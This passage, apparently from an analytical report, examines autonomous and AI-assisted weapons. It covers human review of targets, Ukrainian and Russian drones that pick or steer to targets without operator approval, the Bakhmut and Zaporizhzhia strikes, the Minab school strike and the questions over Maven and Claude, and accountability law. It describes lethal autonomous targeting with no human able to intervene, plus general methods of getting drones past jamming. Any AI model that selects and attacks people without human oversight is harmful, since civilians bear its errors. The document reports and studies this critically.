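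A force could test fairly cheaply how review time affects people's ability to catch false targets. It could mix one false target into every 50 sent for review, with a block to keep it from reaching a weapon, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 out of 20 with ten minutes each and six out of 20 with one minute, commanders would know that reviewers miss far more false targets at the faster pace.

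### Hesitation, fear and fatigue

People who have fought sometimes defend the human check because they have seen it fail. Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls that twenty hours into a battle, his snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

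Ramos still thinks it would be a mistake to hand such decisions to a machine. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But a child crouching in a ruined street may be hiding, playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a computer can only compare the image with patterns it has learned, while a soldier can consider what the child seems to be doing and why.

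He wants to keep human hesitation, among other things. The famous example is Stanislav Petrov, who doubted a missile warning in 1983. There was a trace of the same hesitation in both of Holbrook's experiments. People were less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies. The robot often persuaded them anyway, but their reluctance to kill gave the civilians a little extra protection. A program has such a bias only if its designers put one in, for example by requiring stronger evidence to recommend a strike than to recommend holding fire.

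The case against relying on human judgement is also strong. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, studied civilian casualties for the military and attributed about half of those caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one incident, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. These soldiers could see their targets and were not misled by a machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* and the Australian cadets who shot at men with cameras made the same kind of mistake.

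Fatigue can also make people worse at judging their own reliability. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, participants became more confident in their false alarms as they tired. Automatic cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, but detection with the cues stayed steady as they tired. Confidence is a poor guide to when a second look is needed, so the rules may have to require one after a certain number of hours on duty.

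Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. His human sources all agreed, so he had no obvious reason to stop. A program that compared the proposed target with the known positions of his own men could have given him a reason to wait, while leaving the decision to him.

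## Do faster and more autonomous weapons perform better in war?

If people often check targets badly, letting machines choose them might be better, provided the machines do better in war. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies attack with huge numbers of small explosive drones. Nearly all of it concerns drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to a target a person has picked. "What exists now is task-level autonomy," a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. If such drones hit more often, that is evidence that they steer better, but it does not show whether a machine that picks its own targets picks the right ones.

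### How a drone gets past a jammer

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by watching video from its camera. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, during which the pilot may be unable to see or steer.

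A guidance module can take over before the drone reaches the jammed zone. One Ukrainian module consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck on the video and flips a switch, and the module then guides the drone without a radio link. One program follows the truck from frame to frame, a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as it moves, and another program flies the drone towards it.

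The module also removes the signal delay between pilot and drone. According to CSIS, this delay can be two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. The machine's quicker reactions improve accuracy here, but the pilot can still take as long as before to choose the truck as a target.

Guidance over the last stretch does not help a drone that loses contact with its pilot too far from the target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint in 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of near the targets. Another developer said in May 2025 that crews struggled to get their quadcopters close enough for the guidance to work, and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Some modules hold the drone's height, speed and direction until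 it has crossed the jammed area, which helps if the pilot can regain contact on the other side.

Armies can also overcome jamming without autonomy. Ukraine and Russia both fly drones that trail fibre-optic cables. The cable limits the drone's range but gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact. By April 2026, 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's used such cables, according to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026).

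### The rise from 15 to 75 per cent

The most widely repeated figure for the benefit of guidance comes from the same CSIS study, which reports that guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by that chance.

| Chance of a hit | Roughly whose rate | Drones per hit, on average | Chance that three drones all miss |
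|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Most FPV pilots | 6.7 | 61% |
| 40% | Highly skilled pilots | 2.5 | 22% |
| 75% | Pilots with a guidance module | 1.3 | 2% |

Even if the module adds 15 per cent to the price of a drone, the average cost of a hit falls from the price of 6.7 ordinary drones to that of about 1.5. A crew that launches fewer drones also gives the enemy less time to find it. These gains are large, but the averages assume that each launch is independent. If the first drone failed because the target was behind a hill, the next will probably fail too.

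The figure of 70 to 80 per cent comes from interviews, not from a trial. Bondar writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on it, but some of those companies sell the modules. Success is also loosely defined, since crews expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius". It may hit a tank but miss the spot where a hit would destroy it.

The benefit of a guidance module depends as much on the pilot's hit rate without it. Bondar's interviewees put the hit rate at 10 to 15 per cent for most FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for those flown by highly skilled pilots. In 2025 Ukraine's drone force reported flying 197,710 strike missions in 100 days and verifying 76,859 targets destroyed or neutralised, according to Aeronaut. That is about 39 targets per 100 missions, similar to the rate for highly skilled pilots, although some of the drones may have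 had guidance modules and one mission can hit more than one target. Still, for a good crew the module may at most double the hit rate, rather than multiply it by five. It probably helps inexperienced pilots most, and they can learn to use it in a day or less.

### Newer figures

Most later reports indicate that guidance helps, but their figures vary. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports that drones with the company's TFL-1 module hit their targets in all of the first ten test launches, but in only about half of another brigade's first 20 combat strikes. DroneXL (2026) reports a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture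 of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, but the figure comes from a sales pamphlet.

The HX-2, an AI-guided drone made by the German company Helsing, has hit its targets far more often in tests and exercises than in combat. It reportedly hit with all 17 launches on a German range, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-owned outlet, and hit 15 of 17 targets in a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. In combat it hit five times out of 14, according to a Ukrainian document that the newspaper *Die Welt* obtained. Militarnyi's *WELT* lists unstable video and poor target acquisition among the reasons, while Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the result to Russian jamming instead. In one set of Ukrainian trials, only a quarter of the drones took off.

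Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that Helsing disputes the high failure rate on take-off and says it is too early to judge. The company is right that 14 flights are very few, since five hits in 14 are consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a true hit rate anywhere between 13 and 65 per cent. The drone may also have improved. According to Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade have since said that about 80 per cent of their HX-2s hit. However, they said so in a video made by UNITED24 Media, and no count of their launches is public.

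A reporter watched one crew use the drone near Pokrovsk for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The crew had picked a day with a good forecast. The motor failed to start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but clouds came over and the pilot had to abort. On the next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. That is one success in three if the failed start counts as an attempt, or one in two if it doesn't. A manufacturer can report a considerably higher hit rate by counting only the drones that reach the target area.

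### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported what may be the first killing by drones that chose their own targets. Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that a Ukrainian team had launched ten AI-controlled quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), the drones flew several kilometres to an area that people had selected, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software on each drone searched for targets and attacked them without human approval.

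Kokhanovskyy told the magazine that the team had no connection to the drones and no video from them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. The attack killed at least two Russian soldiers. Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test* reports that the team learned this from later reconnaissance, which also found a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy described the mission as a one-off test.

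Ukraine's government has not confirmed the account. It officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The date is also uncertain. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the best-known one around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

If the account is true, the test shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it works well. Even if each of the two deaths and the truck took a separate drone, there is no explanation in the published reports of what happened to the other seven. They may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the reconnaissance missed. No one has published how the software would have treated a wounded or surrendering soldier, or a civilian. Avoiding harm to anyone else depended entirely on whether the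 people who chose the area were right that only enemies were there.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said that day that it had killed two people and injured nine, including an eight-year-old boy (Pryamyi, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that they were running for shelter.

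Seven weeks later the *New York Times* reported that no pilot had been flying the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a small winged model, flying in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. It had a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code for recognising targets.

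They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, where its software was supposed to find propane tanks and attack one. The drone never reached the tanks because, according to The Insider, it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Bad navigation therefore appears to have been the immediate cause of the deaths, and nothing suggests that the software mistook the victims for propane tanks.

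The evidence is better than the evidence for the Bakhmut test, because investigators had hardware and code to examine. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and Meduza points out that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Bondar told the newspaper these chips were the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI.

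| | Near Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| What people decided | The area and the time, apparently with no limit on the type of target | The petrol station and the type of target |
| What the software decided | Whom and what to attack | Which tank to attack, and the final approach |
| Whether anyone could stop the drones | No, once they had cut the link | No, because they had no antenna |
| Main source | The developer's own account | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage and code |

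The people behind the Zaporizhzhia attack therefore made more of the decision themselves than those behind the Bakhmut test, which is why Sparrow doubted that the Russian drone was fully autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, stresses instead that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". Both are right about the facts. The operators chose the place, and they could have foreseen that people would be at a petrol station in the afternoon.

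These may not be isolated cases. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that could select targets without an operator's approval. Ukraine says it has tested similar systems in Crimea. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, though such guidance need not include choosing the target. There is no public count of how often any of these drones attacked the right target.

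### When conditions differ from training

Developers train recognition software by giving it thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The software learns whatever patterns separated the labels in those pictures. For a tank, these may include the shape of the turret and the dark shadow the tank casts on dry ground. When snow covers the turret and clouds remove the shadow, the software may give the tank a low match score. It may give a high score to something else with the right outline, such as a farm machine under a tarpaulin. If the training pictures included no farm machines, the software may have no better category for one.

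CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness, dense towns and decoys among the conditions that cause problems, and says developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage. An engineer told *Le Monde* that soldiers on foot are especially hard to recognise. People also make mistakes in fog, but a pilot may realise that she cannot see and turn back. A thousand drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at once.

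A change in the weather alone can make software less accurate in war than it was in testing. Suppose it identifies 95 per cent of objects correctly in clear conditions and 60 per cent in snow. If one trial in ten takes place in snow, the testers will accurately report that it is right 91.5 per cent of the time. In a winter campaign with snow on seven days in ten, the same software would be right only 70.5 per cent of the time.

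A drone's tracking can fail even after a person has chosen the right target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Such a failure wastes the drone and, in a town, could also harm civilians nearby.

A hit rate would count the Lancet's error in Zaporizhzhia as a miss but leave out many worse errors. The February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, would count as a hit, because the weapon apparently struck the building its planners had selected. Moffett writes that US officials blamed outdated data, which still listed the school as part of a military compound.

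An accurate drone can also hit targets that are no longer worth attacking. The commander of the crew near Pokrovsk told DW that the HX-2 cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed. If it attacks a burnt-out truck, the crew may record a hit even though the Russians have lost nothing new.

Ukraine's official totals have the same limits. DroneXL (2026) reports 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, but this figure excludes failed launches and does not show how many strikes hit the wrong target. Army Technology explains that units also earn points for confirmed kills. Crews therefore have a good reason to film and submit their successes, but no similar reason to submit their mistakes.

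### More strikes and military results

The best argument that a higher tempo brings military results is Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supplies. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that drones with AI guidance began "relentlessly striking" supply convoys that spring, up to about 150 miles behind the front. Convoys cannot protect a whole highway with jammers, and jamming has less effect on a drone that no longer needs its pilot. RSIS (2026) reports that some drones also dropped mines on roads, which led to travel restrictions on part of a highway in occupied southern Ukraine. It adds that moving depots further back provides only limited protection, because drones can still attack the trucks on the long road to the front.

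Drones seem to be affecting the fighting itself. The Ukrainian analysis group Tochnyi observed that heavier attacks on munitions stores coincided with a fall in Russian artillery fire, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026). Drones also let Ukraine's smaller army fight with fewer soldiers. Kasapoglu argues that Ukraine cannot match Russia's troop numbers but can use robots, AI and data to wear it down.

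The drop in Russian artillery fire is weaker evidence than it seems that Ukrainian attacks on depots have succeeded. Russian guns may be firing less because they lack shells, or because drones have taken over some of their tasks. Michael Clarke, a defence analyst, told Forces News that both armies have come to rely less on conventional artillery. Either army could therefore fire less even if attacks on its depots had failed.

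Sceptics can also point out that a great many strikes have not ended the stalemate. In June 2026 Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops, according to StrategyPage. The monthly averages in 2025 were about 68,000 strikes and 20,000 troops. If the two counts are comparable, strikes tripled but casualties rose by only about half. This shows that the number of strikes is a poor measure of their effect, though it doesn't prove that the extra strikes were wasted, because part of the difference may reflect a sensible shift towards trucks and depots.

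The enemy also adapts. Russia has become much better at finding and hitting targets, yet Kaushal, in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, concludes that Russia still has no coherent way to restore its ability to manoeuvre. Accurate strikes make it dangerous for either army to gather enough troops for an attack, which helps the defender. Air defences can also stop well-guided weapons. Only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range drones reach well-defended targets, according to the RUSI research described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

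On balance, the supply campaign is good evidence that guided drones can hurt an army when they attack something it needs and cannot easily protect. It is much weaker evidence that a faster tempo itself helps. The pace of American strikes in Iran adds little because it does not show how much each target mattered to Iran's forces.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of human and machine control would use the same type of drone against the same kinds of target and choose the form of control for each mission at random: a radio link, a fibre-optic cable, software that steers the drone to a target a person has picked, or software that picks the target itself. Without random assignment, commanders might send the autonomous drones only on clear days, or only on missions too heavily jammed for a pilot, and either choice would distort the result.

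The draw would also separate the effects of autonomy from those of other improvements. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers attribute this to better satellite navigation. A study that compared weapons from 2024 with autonomous ones from 2026 might attribute gains to AI that came from other upgrades, such as a better antenna.

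Researchers would have to count every launch, including drones that never left the catapult, and record what each one hit, who was harmed and which genuine targets it passed over. They would also need a realistic standard of human performance for comparison. Four days before the Zaporizhzhia attack, a Russian drone on a fibre-optic cable hit a petrol station in Kharkiv and injured three people, including a seven-year-old child (Gwara Media, 2026). In June, a Russian crew killed a taxi driver whom it had deliberately "hunted" with an FPV drone, according to the regional governor (Kyiv Independent, *At least 7 killed, 61 injured in Russian attacks across Ukraine*). Such cases are better evidence of the crews' intentions than of the merits of human control, because a pilot who can see a civilian may still choose to attack. The study should therefore use crews that are trying to obey the law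 as its human standard.

Attacks on the wrong target would be the hardest to measure because they are rarer than misses. Researchers would need about 60 launches of each kind of weapon to distinguish reliably between hit rates of 50 and 75 per cent, but about 2,300 of each to distinguish a weapon that attacks the wrong target once in 100 launches from one that does so twice. The test sites would also have to contain harmless objects, which makes a live trial of autonomous targeting unacceptable anywhere near civilians. Researchers could instead run the software on recorded video from piloted missions, note what it would have attacked, and compare that with what the pilots did and what investigators later found on the ground.

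No published study appears to meet these conditions. The brigade's rise in hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent is a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and the HX-2 figures come from different places and were counted in different ways. At the 2025 rate, Ukraine's drone force would complete the 4,600 launches needed for the larger comparison in less than three days, but establishing what each drone hit, much of it behind Russian lines, would take far longer.

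## Has anyone been held to account after automated or AI-assisted strikes?

No court appears to have convicted anyone over a strike in which an autonomous weapon or targeting software picked the wrong target. In 2025, Marta Bo, who studies international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wrote in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving such systems, and no prosecution seems to have followed. Armies also seldom prosecute anyone for mistaken strikes that people planned without AI, partly because of the law.

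### What an accuser has to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. To convict an officer of attacking a school, a prosecutor has to show that the officer meant to attack civilians or a civilian building. Customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means knowing of the risk and taking it anyway. Carelessness is not enough under either, so in an example from Heller, a soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent.

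Suppose targeting software labels a clinic as a command post, and a captain approves the strike after 40 seconds. If she believed the label, she did not intend to attack a clinic. A prosecutor could argue that she was reckless if she had read a test report showing that the software mislabels one clinic in five, but that argument fails if nobody told her the error rate. The short time helps her defence, because she can plausibly say that she noticed nothing wrong. It helps the general who set the pace less, because if he knew that 40 seconds was too short for a proper check, he had plenty of time to consider the risk he was taking.

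Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known about the crimes, while a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, applies something close to the civilian test to the military chain of command. The looser military test would probably lead to the same result, because both tests require a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an honest mistake isn't one.

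American military law punishes service members for dereliction of duty if they had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. A prosecutor need not prove that they meant to hit civilians. Just Security calls this the most realistic charge for a targeting error, but it applies only to people in uniform, so a civilian analyst or a contractor's engineer could not be charged with it.

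A state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of humanitarian law and owes compensation for them, even if nobody had a guilty mind. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a breach, and the United States holds that it is not. But failing to do everything feasible to verify the target is a separate breach. Most claims over honest mistakes made with a fast system would therefore depend on whether someone could feasibly have checked the target again.

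Evidence that a strike broke international law does not guarantee that a court can hear the case. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Iran could still accept that court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but its own officials could then also face prosecution.

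### Heller and Bo on mistakes

Heller, whose comparison of soldiers with machines Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic criticised, accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being criminally responsible. He argues that this counts against the weapons only if the gap in responsibility is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. If a bombardier aims at a military base and an unexpected wind carries the bombs into a village, he has committed no war crime. The same is true of an officer who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions.

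Heller argues that involving more people in building and operating an autonomous weapon can make a conviction easier, since only one of them needs to have known of the danger. Critics often complain that it lets each person blame another. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the fault, but the programmer who tested it did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But aiding a crime normally requires that someone committed one, and the officer in this example did not, which weakens the example.

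Heller is more convincing about repeated errors. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked the wrong people can hardly plead ignorance the next time. He also cites a ruling by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the Naser Orić case, which held that prosecutors need not identify the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the commander's control. That could matter a great deal in a software project with hundreds of contributors, where it may be hard to identify who was responsible.

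Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable, or that anyone can cleanly compare the human gap with the machine one. Armies mostly use people and software together. A programmer's assumption may affect which targets an officer sees, and the officer may miss the resulting error in haste, so it makes little sense to classify the mistake as purely human or mechanical. There are also no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target without AI, and no agreed error rate above which a weapon would be unlawful.

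Bo would change the law to suit these shared errors. She expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, such as failing to supervise a system, and on whether the accused could have foreseen the risk. She also warns against blaming whoever was closest to the accident. As cockpits became more automated, investigators and the public kept blaming pilots for failures the pilots no longer fully controlled.

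Heller is right about the present law, which excuses an honest mistake whether or not a machine contributed to it. But his test compares the error rates of people and machines and leaves out how often they strike. Suppose people carry out 100 strikes a day and choose the wrong target in 1 per cent of them, while a force using software carries out 1,000 and errs in 0.5 per cent. The second force is more accurate, yet it makes five mistakes a day instead of one, and nobody is criminally responsible for any of them. Bo's objection shows why Heller cannot assume that machines will make the gap smaller, though it doesn't prove that they make it larger.

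### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, learned that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. One father came for his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, but they told him their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after he left. A resident gave this account to reporters for the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

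Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead. They include 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and another five were parents. Airwars puts the full death toll at between 157 and 168 and the number of injured at about 100. Other death counts range from 156, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), to about 180.

It is still unclear how many missiles hit the school. According to Just Security, three Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the compound in quick succession, and the second hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered pupils after the first. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, puts the number at two. Associated Press could not verify it. The number matters legally because staff who saw the first impact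 might have been able to stop a later one. If the Navy had programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody may have looked at the first impact before the next missile hit.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had its own website, according to Air Force Times. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly took the target's coordinates from that entry without checking it.

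The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, says an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems were not connected. Analysts could also have found the school by comparing old and new satellite photographs. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says it is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison.

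Staff cuts may have removed another safeguard. Hegseth had sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon created in 2022 at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended the office's work updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

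### The part played by Maven and Claude

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth's office had already referred the question of AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation.

In March, officials speaking anonymously told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human mistake and unlikely to be the result of new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people. The Times also reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Other reports gave Claude a larger role, and The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts may differ partly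 over when a point of interest becomes a target.

According to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images. That is a much weaker claim than Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike.

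According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. His uncertainty is believable, since a federal court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. But that uncertainty also means the company cannot clear Claude of blame.

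The software may have contributed to the error without malfunctioning. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the Defense Intelligence Agency's old label without checking it, it may have "laundered" a human mistake by making it look like a confident analytical finding. An officer who sees a building on a Maven map may assume that the system has compared several current sources, when it has only copied one old entry. In that case, Palantir could truthfully say that its program had worked as designed, even if investigators rightly found that people had relied on it too much.

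Only records of what the officers saw could settle the matter, and an earlier case suggests that such records may not exist. When Airwars asked about the February 2024 strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point". This is weak evidence that AI was not used, because the military cannot tell which of its strikes that month relied on machine learning.

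### Nine months without a published finding

The military knew almost at once that it had struck targets near the school. By 11 March, eleven days after the attack, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. An official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the formal inquiry that followed would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from the strike's planners to those who carried it out. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

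The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. On 19 May its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). An official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That plausibly explains some delay, but the command could have published the main finding while it studied the rest.

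President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Hegseth promised to release the findings "when the appropriate time is right". On 13 July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

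Just Security argues that international law requires the United States to publish the results of its investigations. The rules it cites oblige a state to investigate credible allegations of serious violations and to prosecute where appropriate, but they do not clearly require it to publish the results. A government can therefore investigate thoroughly and keep its findings secret.

### Kunduz and Kabul

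Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a government building that the Taliban had seized. The gunship had moved further out to avoid a possible missile, and its targeting system then pointed the crew to an empty field. They searched for a building that matched the description of the target and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft came closer again, the system indicated the right building, but the crew trusted the description instead. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list on board. MSF staff phoned American officials during the attack, which lasted about half an hour.

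Three days after the attack, General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told the Senate that the strike had been an American decision and had hit the hospital by mistake. President Obama apologised to MSF the next day. Campbell presented the main findings 53 days after the attack, which he called a tragic but avoidable accident caused mainly by human error. In April 2016 the military published a redacted version of the full report and said it had disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from removal from command to letters of reprimand and retraining. The military acknowledged that some of the 16 had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it brought no criminal charges because they had not meant to attack a hospital. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

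The Kabul strike took place on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal and three days after a suicide bombing at the airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. That day drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they thought its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, initially called the strike "righteous". On 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* published evidence that Ahmadi had been loading water containers, the Pentagon admitted the strike was a mistake.

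A review by the Air Force's inspector general, released in November, found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. It also found that surveillance video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike. In December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation not to punish anyone.

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
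|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 42 | 10 | At least 157 |
| Main mistake | A crew matched a description to the wrong building | Analysts took an aid worker for a bomber | Targeting staff relied on an outdated label |
| Time until officials presented their main findings | 53 days | 19 days | More than 270 days, and still waiting |
| Consequences announced | 16 people disciplined, none charged | None | None |

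### Speed, secrecy and the law on mistakes

Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of AI, particularly since people also approved the strike on Minab. But they show that strikes can also go unprosecuted when people decide slowly. The analysts in Kabul had eight hours, and the crew over Kunduz had time to compare two buildings and chose the wrong one. Nobody was prosecuted in either case, which fits the rule that an honest mistake is not a war crime. That rule would apply equally if the officers in the Minab case had spent a week on each target.

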